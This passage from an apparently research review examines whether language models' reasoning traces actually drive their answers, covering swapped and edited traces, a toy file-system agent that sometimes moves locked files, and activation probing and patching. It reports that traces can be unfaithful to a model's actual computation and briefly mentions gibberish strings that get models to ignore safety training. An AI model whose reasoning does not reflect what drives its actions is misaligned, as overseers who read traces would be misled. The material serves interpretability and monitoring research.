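Training on correct traces gave better results than training on incorrect ones in four of the seven comparisons and worse results in three. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that correct traces don't necessarily improve answers, and the table supports this. But the table is weak evidence about what traces do, because in most rows the model does about as well or better without them. The exception is Qwen3-1.7B on MARCO, where both kinds of trace helped a lot and correct ones helped more.

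Unlike swapped traces, incorrect traces quote the same text as the question. A fact chosen for being wrong still carries information, since it rules out one possible answer. The models also did not learn to write consistently wrong traces. On CoTemp, the two small models trained on incorrect traces still quoted the right fact 57% and 74% of the time.

Bhambri and colleagues also ran a chi-squared test on the models trained on incorrect traces, to see whether correct answers tended to come with correct traces. The test statistics were 0.34 and 2.93, both below the threshold of 3.84, so the researchers concluded that answer correctness and trace correctness are independent. But a result below the threshold only means the test did not detect a connection. The second value corresponds to a p-value of about 0.09, so a modest connection remains quite possible.

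Other studies corrupt traces more mildly. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on long mathematical traces that all ended in wrong answers. These models reached 97.7% of the accuracy of models trained on traces with right answers. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models learn a way of working, such as breaking a problem into parts, more than facts. However, a trace with a wrong final answer can still be mostly sound, and each of these traces addressed the problem it was paired with.

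*Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that model-written traces with wrong final answers can be better training material than human-written solutions. It attributes this to model-written text being closer to what the trained model would produce. This effect could complicate any comparison between sets of traces that differ in style as well as correctness. The maze swap avoids the problem because both training sets contain the same logs.

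### Why a swapped trace might help

The swapped Wilson model's 73-point lead over the solution-only model is the result that most needs explaining. Researchers have suggested several explanations, and more than one could be true.

One possible explanation is that a swapped log works like filler tokens, giving the network extra positions for parallel computation before it outputs a plan. An easy test is to train a model with the same fixed log, or a row of dots, in front of every plan. If that model also scored about 83%, the extra positions would be enough to explain the result. Valmeekam and colleagues did not include such a model. In iGSM and Qwen3-8B, the extra positions brought no clear benefit.

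Another explanation is consistency of format. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that a model may only need a consistent pattern in the training data "to fit itself" to, which would account for the dip in the U-shaped curve. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) give some support for this in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, which tests a model on GSM8K word problems. They fine-tuned the model on eight short examples of false addition, such as 655 + 115 = 26, and then applied GRPO. The model solved 69.3% of the test problems, compared with 60.7% when they first fine-tuned it on correct GSM8K solutions instead and 35.0% with GRPO alone.

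Misra and colleagues conclude that a model learns the layout of a response from fine-tuning and finds the reasoning during reinforcement learning. This doesn't show that the reasoning is unimportant, because the model may well write sound steps by the end of GRPO. Consistency alone also can't explain the maze result, because a training set with no traces is perfectly consistent, and the model trained on one scored only 10%.

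Kambhampati and colleagues also propose, as a speculative idea, that traces act as "prompt augmentations". For a task prompt T, there may be some extra text PA that makes the model more likely to solve the task:

P(Sol(LLM(T + PA), T)) > P(Sol(LLM(T), T))

Here LLM(x) is what the model writes after x, and Sol(y, T) means that y solves T. Training would teach the model to produce a suitable PA for each task, and the PA wouldn't have to make sense to people. They compare such a PA to the gibberish strings that can get a model to ignore its safety training.

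The inequality holds whenever the extra text helps, so a perfectly logical derivation would satisfy it too. The proposal becomes more specific if the best text differs from problem to problem, because giving a swapped model a log it wrote for another maze should then lower its accuracy. The two nearly identical traces about canned peas suggest that, at least in iGSM, the swapped model doesn't tailor its trace to the problem.

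Swapped traces might also make the task easier to learn. To predict the next line of any A* log, a network has to learn which cells are adjacent and how coordinates relate to distances, and this knowledge helps it plan in any maze. Plans alone give it much less text to learn from. Qwen3-8B's success without traces suggests that the small solution-only model's 10% may be a failure of training. Researchers could check this by training a small model on logs first and then only on mazes and plans. If it did well without writing a log, the benefit would come from training on logs rather than from writing one before answering.

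Finally, a model may learn to ignore its trace. This would explain why training on swapped traces does no harm, but not why it helps.

### What a swapped model can and can't show about a normal one

There is good reason to expect a swapped model to ignore its trace. In the swapped training set, the trace is independent of the problem, and once the problem is known it adds nothing about the answer:

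P(answer | problem, trace) = P(answer | problem)

A model that fitted these data perfectly would give the same answer whatever trace came before it.

In the normal training set, each trace contains the route, so a model can fit the data by copying the route from the trace, working it out from the maze, or combining the two. Swapping the traces rules out copying. Training still succeeds, which shows that a model can learn the task without meaningful traces. This doesn't show that a model trained on correct traces ignores them, because that model may have learned to copy.

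The accuracy figures are weak evidence that the normal model's plan depended on its trace. If the normal and swapped Searchformer-style models both ignored their traces, we might expect them to score about the same, but the normal one scored 33 points lower. A model that copies its plan from its trace will fail whenever the trace is wrong, which could explain the lower score. The gap could also have other causes, such as the difficulty of learning to write correct traces, so we would have to edit the normal model's trace to find out whether its plan depends on it.

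## Editing or swapping the trace before the model answers

Researchers can test whether a trained model uses its trace by editing the trace while keeping the problem and the model's weights fixed. If the model always picks the most likely next token, any change in its answer must come from the edit. If it samples tokens at random, researchers have to repeat the test and compare averages with and without the edit.

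### The edit-and-continue procedure

To test a single value, researchers take these steps:

1. Give the trained model a problem and let it write its trace.
2. Replace one value in the trace with a different one.
3. Delete everything after that value.
4. Let the model continue from there to its answer.
5. Compare the answer with the one the edited trace implies and the one the problem implies.

Consider a 2 × 2 grid sum:

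```
1 3
2 5
```

The trace lists the best total for each cell, row by row: 1, 4, 3, 9. The last total is 5 plus the larger of 4 and 3, so the answer is 9.

Suppose we change the 4 to 7 and delete the rest. The model must then write the two totals in the bottom row. The first is still 3, because it doesn't depend on the cell we edited. The last is 7 + 5 = 12 if the model uses the 7, or 9 if it recomputes from the grid.

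Suppose instead that we lower the 3 to 2. The larger of 4 and 2 is still 4, so the answer should be 9 whether or not the model uses its trace. We therefore can't tell from an unchanged answer if the model used it. Raising the 3 to 6 would be a better test, because a model that used the 6 would answer 11.

The deletion in step 3 also matters. If we changed the 4 to 7 but left the rest in place, the trace would read 1, 7, 3, 9. A model that copies its answer from the last total would answer 9 and seem to have ignored its trace, although the answer came from it.

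Sometimes the answer matches neither prediction. If the model answered 10 after we changed the 4 to 7, we would know that the edit had an effect, but not how the model arrived at 10.

Researchers can also replace the model's whole trace with one written for another problem. This larger change is more likely to affect the answer, but it doesn't show which part of the trace mattered.

### Changing numbers in multiplication and grid sums

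Zhu and colleagues used the edit-and-continue procedure on 4 × 4 grid sums and on products of two four-digit numbers. They changed one number in each trace that their fine-tuned models wrote. The new number had as many digits as the old one, and multi-digit numbers also kept their first digit, so that the new value wouldn't be wildly out of range. They counted an edit as successful if the model's output matched a simulation that used the new value.

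In multiplication, 7,383 of 9,999 edits (74%) succeeded. In one example, the trace for 8493 × 7 begins with 3 × 7 = 21, which gives the digit 1 and a carry of 2. When the researchers changed the carry to 4, the model wrote 59471 instead of 59451, because 9 × 7 + 4 is 67 rather than 65.

The 2,616 failures had several causes:

| Cause | Edits |
|---|---|
| Shortcut on an easy multiplication | 1,291 |
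| Mistake in adding the partial products | 767 |
| Partial product that conflicts with its own digits | 496 |
| Number copied wrongly into the addition | 6 |
| Other | 56 |

Most shortcuts occur when the model multiplies by 0 or 1. In one trace, the researchers changed a carry from 0 to 9 in the steps for 7967 × 1000. The model adjusted the next digit to match but still gave the product as 7967000. It seems to have copied 7967 from the problem instead of assembling the product from the digits in its trace. An edit can therefore change the next line of a trace without changing the answer.

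Shortcuts account for 13% of all edits and are the clearest cases of a model bypassing its trace. Addition mistakes are more ambiguous, since a model may use the new value and then add wrongly, so the 74% could understate how often the answer depends on the edited number. But some edits changed the result at the end of the trace, and a model can pass that test just by copying one number.

The success rate was significantly higher for grid sums, but some of those edits could not have changed the answer. The best route through a 4 × 4 grid passes through 7 of the 16 cells, and lowering a total in any of the other 9 has no effect. If the edits are spread evenly over the cells and half of them lower the total, about 28% of all edits (9/16 × 1/2) have no effect. If the researchers compared only final answers, these edits would count as successes even for a model that ignored its trace.

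### Models that can solve the problem without a trace

The model that Zhu and colleagues tested could not multiply four-digit numbers without a trace, so it could bypass the trace only at easy steps. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) tests pretrained models that can sometimes solve the whole problem without a trace. In one task, the model reads a short Python function, lists the value of each variable line by line, and then gives the function's output. One function adds 1 to its input to get y, then returns twice y. For an input of 3, the trace records y = 4 and the output is 8. If the researchers change the trace to y = 7, a model that uses it should answer 14.

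The table shows how often the models' answers agreed with the trace before and after the researchers changed it.

| Model | Agrees with its own trace | Agrees with the changed trace |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 26% | 26% |
| Qwen3 8B | 55% | 35% |
| Qwen3 32B | 66% | 27% |
| Qwen3 235B | 74% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 60% | 47% |

The largest Qwen model's answers matched its own traces most often and the changed traces least often. Somov and colleagues suggest that models with stronger coding skills compute the output directly from the function. These models' traces and answers would then usually agree because both are correct, not because one produces the other.

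Some changes in this experiment do not separate the two routes. When a model's own trace was wrong, the researchers replaced it with a correct one, so the trace and the problem implied the same answer, as they do when we lower the 3 to 2 in the grid.

The models might also ignore the changed value because they treat it as an error. The researchers told two smaller models to trust the trace over the problem. On the code task, the share of cases in which the answer matched the trace both before and after the change stayed at 30% for Qwen3 8B and rose from 22% to 25% for Llama 3.1 8B.

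Requiring the model to pass its trace to a tool that calculates the output had a much larger effect and nearly eliminated the gap between the two kinds of agreement. But the tool makes the answer depend on the trace by design, so the test then measures only whether the model copies the changed trace accurately.

### A file system with hidden changes

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) studies a task in which the right action depends on a changing state. The model operates a toy file system with three log files and a report, each either locked or unlocked. It has to move every unlocked log file to an archive, never touch a locked file, and leave the report locked at the end. It gives one command per turn, for up to eight turns.

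The first message lists which files are locked. After the second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job toggles the lock on a random file, and a message names the file but doesn't give its new state. A program can replay the history to work out exactly which files are locked at each point, so it can tell whether any command breaks the rule.

The researchers tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, which can either reason before each command or give the command directly, so the same network runs with and without a trace, unlike in a comparison with a solution-only model. The violation rate is the share of attempts to move or delete a file that target a locked one. Over whole episodes, the rate was 22.8% without reasoning and about 2% with it for Qwen3-8B, and 15.2% and about 4% for Qwen3.5-9B.

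Models that choose different commands soon face different situations. To compare them fairly, Mouseli and Moayedi also took 400 saved histories per model and varied only the text between the history and the next command. The table gives violation rates, with the number of violations and attempts in parentheses.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% (21 of 43) | 40% (21 of 52) |
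| Dots | 47% (27 of 58) | 40% (21 of 53) |
| Reasoning from another episode | 82% (23 of 28) | 40% (10 of 25) |
| Correct table of locks and locations | 32% (32 of 101) | 16% (20 of 128) |
| The model's own reasoning | 6% (3 of 52) | 4% (2 of 46) |

There were few attempts because the model often did something else, such as checking a file, but the drop from 49% to 6% is far too large to be chance. The dots took up as many tokens as the model's own reasoning and had no clear benefit, so extra token positions alone don't explain the improvement.

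A correct table of the locks helped much less than reasoning did. Given the table, Qwen3-8B often moved a file that the table listed as locked. It also checked files less often and moved them more often, so it committed more violations in total than without the table. The model's reasoning must therefore do more than work out which files are locked. It probably also helps the model connect that information to the commands the task allows.

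### Reasoning left over from earlier turns

By default, these models discard their reasoning after each turn. Mouseli and Moayedi also kept it in the prompt to test whether it served as a memory. Reasoning at the current turn lowered Qwen3-8B's violation rate by 20.9 percentage points. When the model reasoned at the current turn, also keeping its earlier reasoning lowered the rate by only 0.5 points. In episodes twice as long, keeping the earlier reasoning lowered the rate by 2.8 points.

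Old notes can also mislead the model. The researchers picked 75 cases in which Qwen3-8B had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, then used a toggle to lock that file. When the model gave its command without reasoning again, it moved the locked file in 10 cases with its notes removed and in 31 with them left in. When it kept its notes and reasoned again, it moved the file in 21 cases. New reasoning made the model more responsive to the change, but the model still often missed it.

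### Swapping the reasoning for two opposite cases

To test whether the command depends on the content of the trace, Mouseli and Moayedi made pairs of histories that differ only in whether a particular log file starts out locked. No later message mentions the lock. The model wrote a separate trace for each version, and they then tried every combination of history and trace. The table shows the number of pairs in which the model's next command moved the file.

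| File's actual state | Reasoning written for | Qwen3-8B (114 pairs) | Qwen3.5-9B (104 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | Locked | 0 | 0 |
| Locked | Unlocked | 43 | 41 |
| Unlocked | Locked | 2 at most | 2 at most |
| Unlocked | Unlocked | 45 | 41 |

Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file when it used its own reasoning, but it did so in 43 of 114 pairs when given reasoning written for the opposite case, in which the file was unlocked. When the file really was unlocked, the same reasoning led it to move the file in only 45 pairs, and in the others its next command was something else. The swapped-in reasoning therefore had nearly its full usual effect, even though the history contradicted it.

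The researchers then made a much smaller edit, changing only the explicit statements about the file's lock, such as "beta.log is locked", and leaving the rest of the model's reasoning alone. This changed whether the file moved in only one pair across both models. The edit did make the model more likely to move a locked file. For Qwen3-8B, it raised the log-probability of that command by 28% as much as a full swap did, but this wasn't enough to change the command.

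The lock statements may still matter, because the researchers, unlike Zhu and colleagues, left everything after the edit in place, including the model's plan. One edited trace listed alpha.log as unlocked but still contained a warning not to touch that file and the conclusion that only report.txt was unlocked. The model then locked report.txt, in line with that conclusion. The edit also missed some statements about the lock, such as "it's unlocked". To test whether a lock statement affects the plan, researchers would have to delete everything after the statement and let the model plan again.

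Mouseli and Moayedi repeated the swap with files whose lock had changed once since the start. Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 4 of 122 pairs when given its own reasoning and in 39 when given reasoning for the opposite case. Qwen3.5-9B was an exception, and the table gives its results on 303 pairs.

| Reasoning | Moved the file when locked | Moved the file when unlocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 13 |
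| Its own | 7 | 12 |
| Written for the opposite case | 12 | 7 |

Reasoning stopped most of the unsafe moves but didn't lead to more correct ones, and swapping it made little difference. The model may still have been using its trace. Its reasoning led to almost the same behavior in both cases, so swapping it could change little. The swap also reversed the two counts, from 7 and 12 to 12 and 7, as we would expect if the command depended on the trace. In another 303 pairs, in which the lock had not changed, the same model moved the locked file 155 times with reasoning for the opposite case and never with its own.

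### Training a model to resist a wrong trace

Training can change how much a model depends on its trace. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Critical Training*, studied this in ALFWorld, a simulated household where a model does chores by typing commands. They showed Qwen3-8B two actions, one taken by an expert and one the model had suggested earlier. Using reinforcement learning, they rewarded it for choosing the expert's action but didn't score its reasoning.

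They then tested the original and trained models on 400 new pairs of actions. In one condition, they inserted a plausible argument for the wrong action as if the model had written it, and let the model write only its choice.

| Result | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with its own reasoning | 45.00% | 86.50% |
| Correct without reasoning | 46.25% | 80.75% |
| Correct after a wrong argument | 2.25% | 50.75% |
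| Chose the action that the wrong argument favored | 81.75% | 28.25% |

The original model was no more accurate with its own reasoning than without any, yet it usually acted on a wrong argument. A model's choice can therefore depend heavily on its trace even if the trace doesn't improve the model's accuracy.

The trained model did not follow most wrong arguments, so it was more accurate under this test and less dependent on the trace. That is an improvement for someone who wants the chores done, but it makes the model's actions harder to predict from its trace, because the model more often does something other than the action its trace supports. The trained model still depends on its trace to some extent, since its accuracy was 36 points lower after a wrong argument than with its own reasoning.

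Training can also make a model's answer depend more on its trace. Somov and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to prefer answers that followed from a changed trace. On the code task, the share of cases in which its answer agreed with the trace both before and after the trace was changed rose from 22% to 34%.

### How an edit can mislead

A model may react to an edited trace just because the edit is unlike anything in its training data. For instance, a maze model trained on correct A* logs has never seen a line that opens a wall cell, so if its plan changes after such an edit, the unfamiliar line may have disrupted the model. Researchers can reduce this risk by making the new text look natural. In one experiment in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), a second language model writes the next step in the first person so that it fits the reasoning so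 far.

Researchers can also make a control edit that changes the tokens but not the meaning. Mouseli and Moayedi changed "locked" to "LOCKED" in the same places where they had reversed the lock statements. The capitalization had almost no effect, so the shift they saw after reversing the statements came from the new meaning.

A model may also correct the edit. Suppose that in the 2 × 2 grid, a model normally reads the 4 from its trace. When it finds a 7 there, it might detect the conflict with the grid and use 4 anyway. It would then answer 9, just like a model that never reads its trace. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* notes that models often give the same answer after their trace is corrupted, more so on some tasks than on others. Some of those unchanged answers may come from models that detected the corruption. An unchanged answer is therefore weaker evidence than one that changes exactly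 as the edit predicts.

The third problem is that the trace may already contain the answer. The model can then copy it, so the test shows little about the earlier steps. Copying can hide the effect of an edit, as it may have done when the researchers reversed the lock statements but left the plan in place. It can also make the reasoning seem more important than it is, because a transplanted trace usually includes its conclusion. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replaced a driving model's trace with a wrong one, and the model's score for navigation decisions fell from 72% to 12%. The model clearly used the trace, but it may have needed only the conclusion.

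Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, guarded against this in a study of three models playing four-in-a-row on a 4 × 9 board. They first deleted the paragraphs that announced the model's move, which changed at most 2.1% of moves. When they also deleted all the analysis of the chosen move, 32% to 60% of moves changed, depending on the model. Deleting the longest analysis of a different move instead changed at most 1.2%.

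When only the paragraphs about the chosen move and its immediate consequences were put back, the model's choice differed from the original in fewer than 5% of cases. Restoring the deeper lookahead made little further difference. The models wrote out long sequences of possible moves but seem to have made little use of them. However, a model might just pick from the moves that its trace discusses, and deleting every paragraph about a move removes it from those options.

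### The missing maze experiment

Valmeekam and colleagues do not report editing a trained maze model's trace before the model wrote its plan, and no one else seems to have published such an experiment. The four-in-a-row study is the closest to one among planning tasks.

A transplant could show fairly easily whether the normal model gets its plan from its log, because the models are small and a program can extract the route from any log. In the simplest version, researchers would take two Wilson mazes with the same start and goal but different walls, then have the model write a plan after seeing the first maze and the log for the second. If the plan followed the second maze's route, even through walls in the first, the model must have got it from the log. If it followed the first maze's route, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model might never use its log or might use it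 only when it fits the maze.

A maze with two equally short routes avoids this ambiguity. Imagine a 3 × 3 maze with one wall in the center, its start at the bottom left and its goal at the top right:

```
. . G
. # .
S . .
```

One route goes up and then across, the other goes across and then up, and both take four moves. Every free cell has f = 4, so A* can explore the cells in different orders, and how it breaks ties determines which route appears in the log. Both logs are correct for this maze, so neither contains an error for the model to correct.

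Researchers would give the model this maze twice, once with each log. If the model takes its plan from the log, its plan will change when the log changes. If it works from the maze alone, it will give the same plan both times. The real test mazes would have to be much larger, because a model might solve this one without a log. They should also be ones that a solution-only model usually fails to solve.

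The Searchformer-style model would suit this test, since its training mazes can contain loops. Its training logs should break ties at random, as in one of Lehnert and colleagues' datasets, so that both logs resemble its training data. As a control, the researchers could run the same test on the model trained on swapped traces. That model had no useful routes to copy during training, so its plan should stay the same.

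Giving the model a complete search log would show only whether it copies the route already in the log. To test the search itself, researchers could cut each log off soon after it starts down one route and let the model finish both the log and the plan.

If the normal model's plan switched with the log and the swapped model's plan did not, the two models would be finding their plans in different ways. If neither plan switched, we would have much stronger evidence than we have now that the normal model's log does not affect its plan.

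## Tracing the influence inside the network

Editing a trace can show that the answer depends on the text, but not how the text affects the answer inside the network, or whether the network had computed the answer before it wrote the trace. To study these questions, researchers examine the numbers the network computes as it runs, and sometimes change them.

At every token, each layer of a transformer produces a list of numbers called an activation, or hidden state. Later positions use the activations of earlier ones through a mechanism called attention. The activation at a written "24" can therefore encode more than the number 24, such as a plan for the next step or an early estimate of the answer.

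### Probes, attention suppression and activation patching

In the pen problem, the trace reads "4 × 6 = 24" and the model answers 29. To test whether the network already represents the 24 before it starts writing, we could collect activations at the last token of each of thousands of similar problems and train a probe, a small and usually linear classifier, to predict the product from them. If the probe does well on new problems, the product can be read from the activations at that point.

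A value that can be read from a model's activations may still have no effect on its output. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Shalev Merin (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B prompts of the form "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". The model never writes the country, but a simple classifier could identify it from the middle and later layers at the prompt's last token with 92% to 100% accuracy. Replacing the whole activation at that token with one from a prompt about a city in another country did not change the answer in any layer up to the 20th. The same replacement at the city's name made the model answer with the other country's capital in 82% to 84% of prompts. Mouseli and Moayedi found a similar result with text in their file-system study, where a model often moved locked files even with a correct table of locks in its context.

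A failed probe also does not show that a value is absent. Shalev Merin also made sets of prompts that differed in a single digit, so any difference between their later activations had to come from that digit. Comparing activations at the last prompt token within a set identified the digit with an average accuracy of at least 79% in all four models tested. An ordinary probe, which uses one prompt at a time, was 12% to 27% accurate, and at most 52% accurate after training on 45,000 questions.

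Attention suppression stops later tokens from attending to a chosen span. In the pen problem, we could block every later position from attending to the "24" and see whether the model still predicts 29. If the prediction changes, the model was using something from that span, though the test doesn't show what. As with edits to the text, researchers need a control, such as blocking other spans. If the prediction doesn't change, the model may have recomputed the 24 from the 4 and the 6.

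Activation patching replaces activations in one run with those from another. We could run the model on a problem with 7 boxes of 3 pens and 5 loose pens, copy its activation at the product, 21, and insert it at the "24" in the first run. The text still reads 24, but a model that uses the value stored there should now answer 26. Patching is the best of the three methods for testing cause because it allows such a specific prediction. However, a patch tests only the places the researcher chose, and it moves everything stored there, not just the value of interest.

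### When the answer forms

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, published in the Findings of EACL, used probes and patching on small arithmetic problems such as:

```
A = 3 + B, B = 4 + 1, A = ?
```

After seeing three worked examples, the models wrote traces in a fixed format:

```
A = 3 + B, B = 4 + 1, B = 5, A = 3 + B, A = 3 + 5, A = 8
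```

The researchers trained a separate probe for every token, layer and variable, with 10,000 problems for training and 2,000 for testing. The table gives the best probe accuracy before and during the trace in Qwen2.5-7B.

| Problem | Value | Before the trace | During the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps | B (sub-answer) | 50.5% | 100% |
| | A (answer) | 17.9% | 97.4% |
| Three steps | C (first sub-answer) | 50.6% | 100% |
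| | B (second sub-answer) | 22.6% | 100% |
| | A (answer) | 18.1% | 100% |
| Two steps plus an irrelevant equation | C (not needed) | 43.7% | 23.7% |

A value counted as computed once a probe passed 90%. By that standard, the model computed every value that needed calculation while it was writing, and it never computed the irrelevant one. Eight other models showed the same pattern on the two-step problems.

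They then patched activations between problems with different answers, one equation and four layers at a time, while keeping the text fixed. Patches in the trace could switch the final answer to the other problem's answer, but patches in the question had little effect. Likewise, patching "B = 4 + 1" in the trace changed the sub-answer 5 that followed, while patching the same equation in the question had almost no effect. In models outside the Qwen family, the question had a weak influence on this sub-answer.

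Kudo and colleagues conclude that the traces faithfully reflect the models' internal computation. The patches show that the answer came through the trace in this task, but the format makes it very easy for the model to rely on the trace. The trace restates each equation just before solving it, and by the end the model only has to add 3 and 5. A trace that left more of the work undone might not control the answer so completely.

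Shalev Merin retested part of this result on Qwen2.5-7B. For problems answered without a trace, the retest replaced the activations at all five tokens between the sub-answer's equation and the token just before the answer. If the model had worked out the sub-answer early and carried it forward by itself, the answer should have changed in a predictable way. It did in 0.2% to 0.3% of pairs, compared with 88% to 90% when activations were replaced at one of the original numbers. This fits Kudo and colleagues' account of the sub-answer. In a second version of the test, the model gave the answer to the other problem in the pair 8% of the time, so it may carry the final answer forward weakly. For runs with a trace, the retest could not show whether the network already held the sub-answer before writing.

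Researchers can also patch activations from a run with a trace into a run without one. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) takes the activation at a single trace token in a GSM8K problem and inserts it at the end of a prompt that asks for an immediate answer. If the model then answers correctly, that one activation was enough to recover the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses the same method and notes that activations from a trace with a wrong answer can still recover the right one. The activations may therefore hold correct information even when the text is wrong.

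Some of what a trace adds may not be specific to the problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) used simple word problems and patched activations from runs with traces into runs without them. Patches from the same question helped most, but patches from a different question, which carried the wrong numbers, also helped.

### Planning before writing

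Ye and colleagues found that their iGSM models represented which quantities the answer required before they started to write. They cut the text off after the question, added the name of one quantity, and trained a probe to predict whether the answer required that quantity. In the salt marsh problem, for example, the answer requires the number of ilea but not the number of walruses. The probe was right 99.8% of the time on problems with 15 operations and 94.7% on problems with 23. Other probes identified which quantities depended on which, even for quantities that the question didn't involve.

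The probes also helped explain mistakes. On re-asked questions, the models sometimes computed quantities they didn't need. In 51% to 68% of those cases, depending on problem length, the probe had labeled the quantity as necessary before the model wrote its first step. Some of the extra steps therefore seem to come from a faulty plan rather than a slip during writing. But Ye and colleagues didn't change the activations, so they didn't show that the plan controls the trace.

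This doesn't contradict the results of Kudo and colleagues, who probed for the values themselves. A network can encode which quantities it will need (the ilea, the manatees and the salivary glands) without encoding the answer, 14. If the plan works by determining what the trace computes, it affects the answer through the trace.

### Carries in multi-digit addition

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) combined all three methods to study addition in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model whose developers released a copy from each stage of post-training. The first copy (SFT) was trained to imitate example responses. The second (DPO) was also trained on pairs of better and worse responses, and the final one was further trained with reinforcement learning that rewards checkable answers.

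Addition has a convenient hidden variable, the carry. In 1237 + 2145 = 3382, the units add up to 12, so the model writes 2 and carries 1. If someone could switch only that carry to 0 inside the network, the answer should become 3372.

Dalton probed the SFT and final models for the carry coming into each column. The baseline in the table is the accuracy of always choosing the more common value.

| Location | Baseline | SFT model | Final model |
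|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 57.3% | 71.1% | 73.8% |
| Two-thirds through the trace | 57.3% | 57.2% | 60.8% |
| Digits of the answer | 57.0% | 66.9% | 63.0% |

The two models are about equally hard to read with probes, which hardly beat the baseline in the middle of the trace. Each probe was trained on at most 192 problems, so the low scores may be due more to the probes than to the network.

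Attempts to switch the carry mostly failed. Pushing the activations along the direction the probe found had no more effect than pushing them in random directions. A second method, distributed alignment search, learns which part of an activation to swap between two problems. On 64 new pairs, it produced the predicted answer for one pair (1.6%) in the SFT model and eight (12.5%) in the final model. Directly patching the eight tokens before the relevant column never produced the predicted answer. The network may spread the carry over many tokens and layers, or the patches may have missed the right place. Dalton's results fit either explanation.

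Attention suppression was more informative. Dalton divided 202 traces into 5,598 short statements, blocked attention to each one in turn, and measured how much this changed the model's predictions for the rest of the fixed trace and the answer. Statements that applied a carry, such as "5 + 1 (carry) = 6", mattered more to the DPO and final models than to the SFT model. Repetitions of the question mattered little to any of them. However, the difference isn't specific to carries, because the later models were more sensitive in general. Blocking any statement changed the final model's predictions for the next one nearly twice as much as it changed the SFT model's.

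Dalton also let each model continue from the same partial trace with the block still in place. Blocking only the statement that applied a carry was no worse than blocking a random statement, perhaps because the statement before it usually gives the carry too. Blocking both had a large effect on the share of correct answers:

| Model | No block | Random pair blocked | Carry pair blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
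| SFT | 92.9% | 89.3% | 57.1% |
| DPO | 78.6% | 71.4% | 60.7% |
| Final | 92.9% | 78.6% | 53.6% |

The percentages are all multiples of 1/28, so they seem to come from 28 problems. With the carry pair blocked instead of a random pair, the SFT model answered nine fewer problems correctly and the final model seven fewer. The carry statements clearly matter, but these figures don't suggest that they matter more after later training. The evidence for that claim is mainly the fixed-trace scores. Blocking the carry pair also changed digits in other columns, so the models lost more than the value of one carry.

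Swapping traces between the models showed a clearer difference. The final model's traces led to more correct answers in all three models than the earlier models' traces did. In a separate test on 100 shorter problems, the SFT model got 89% right after its own traces and 96% after the final model's. The final model got 91% after SFT traces and 95% after its own. Without a trace, the two models scored 99% and 98%, so they followed the traces even though they could solve nearly all the problems without them.

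In ten of these problems, the SFT model's trace led to a wrong answer although both models could answer correctly without a trace. When Dalton gave both models these wrong traces, cut off just before the final answer, the SFT model gave the same wrong answer all ten times, while the final model gave it seven times and the right answer three times. These effects are strong, but the problems were chosen because the trace was wrong. The supplied text may also have already contained the wrong total, in which case the models only had to copy it.

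Dalton also interrupted the traces of four- and six-digit problems at various points and asked for the answer. The models could often answer correctly before the trace began, but their accuracy then fell sharply and recovered only near the end. In fewer than 19% of cases, the model was correct halfway through and at every later interruption. The partial results in an unfinished trace may mislead a model that has to answer at once. Even so, a model that can answer before writing doesn't necessarily keep that answer while it writes.

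### A circuit that reads the trace

In very small networks, researchers can sometimes work out the whole mechanism, or circuit, by which a model uses its trace. Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024), in *Iteration Head*, did this for transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer. One of their tasks is parity, in which the model reads a list of 0s and 1s and has to say whether the number of 1s is odd. The trace gives the running result after each digit, with 1 for odd and 0 for even. For the input 1 1 0 1, the sequence is:

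```
position:  1  2  3  4   5   6  7  8  9
token:     1  1  0  1  end  1  0  0  1
```

Suppose the model has written the first two results and now has to write the third. It is at position 7, where the token is the latest result, 0. The circuit works as follows:

1. The first attention head finds the "end" marker and reads off its position, 5.
2. The first feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately, calculates 7 − 5 + 1 = 3, so the model needs the third digit of the input.
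3. The second attention head looks at position 3 and fetches the digit there, 0.
4. The second feed-forward layer adds this digit to the latest result, 0, which is already available at the current position. The sum is even, so the model writes 0.

At position 8 the same steps fetch the fourth digit, 1, and the model writes 1.

The trained networks behaved as this account predicts. After the marker, the first head attended almost entirely to the marker and the second to the matching digit, whatever the digits were. Cabannes and colleagues also took a network trained to copy lists and retrained only its last feed-forward layer on parity. It reached 100% accuracy, which makes sense if the attention heads retrieve the inputs for both tasks and only the final step differs.

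In this circuit, the model gets its previous result from the token it has just written. Changing the 0 at position 7 to a 1 should therefore flip every later result.

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, tried this kind of edit on harder tasks with 60 possible states. One task resembles the cup game, with the trace recording the arrangement of five objects after each shuffle. A false state earlier in the trace hardly affected the next step, but when the latest state was false, accuracy on the next step fell to 1.7%. Random guessing among 60 states would be just as accurate, so the figure alone doesn't show whether the network applied the next shuffle to the false state or gave an arbitrary answer.

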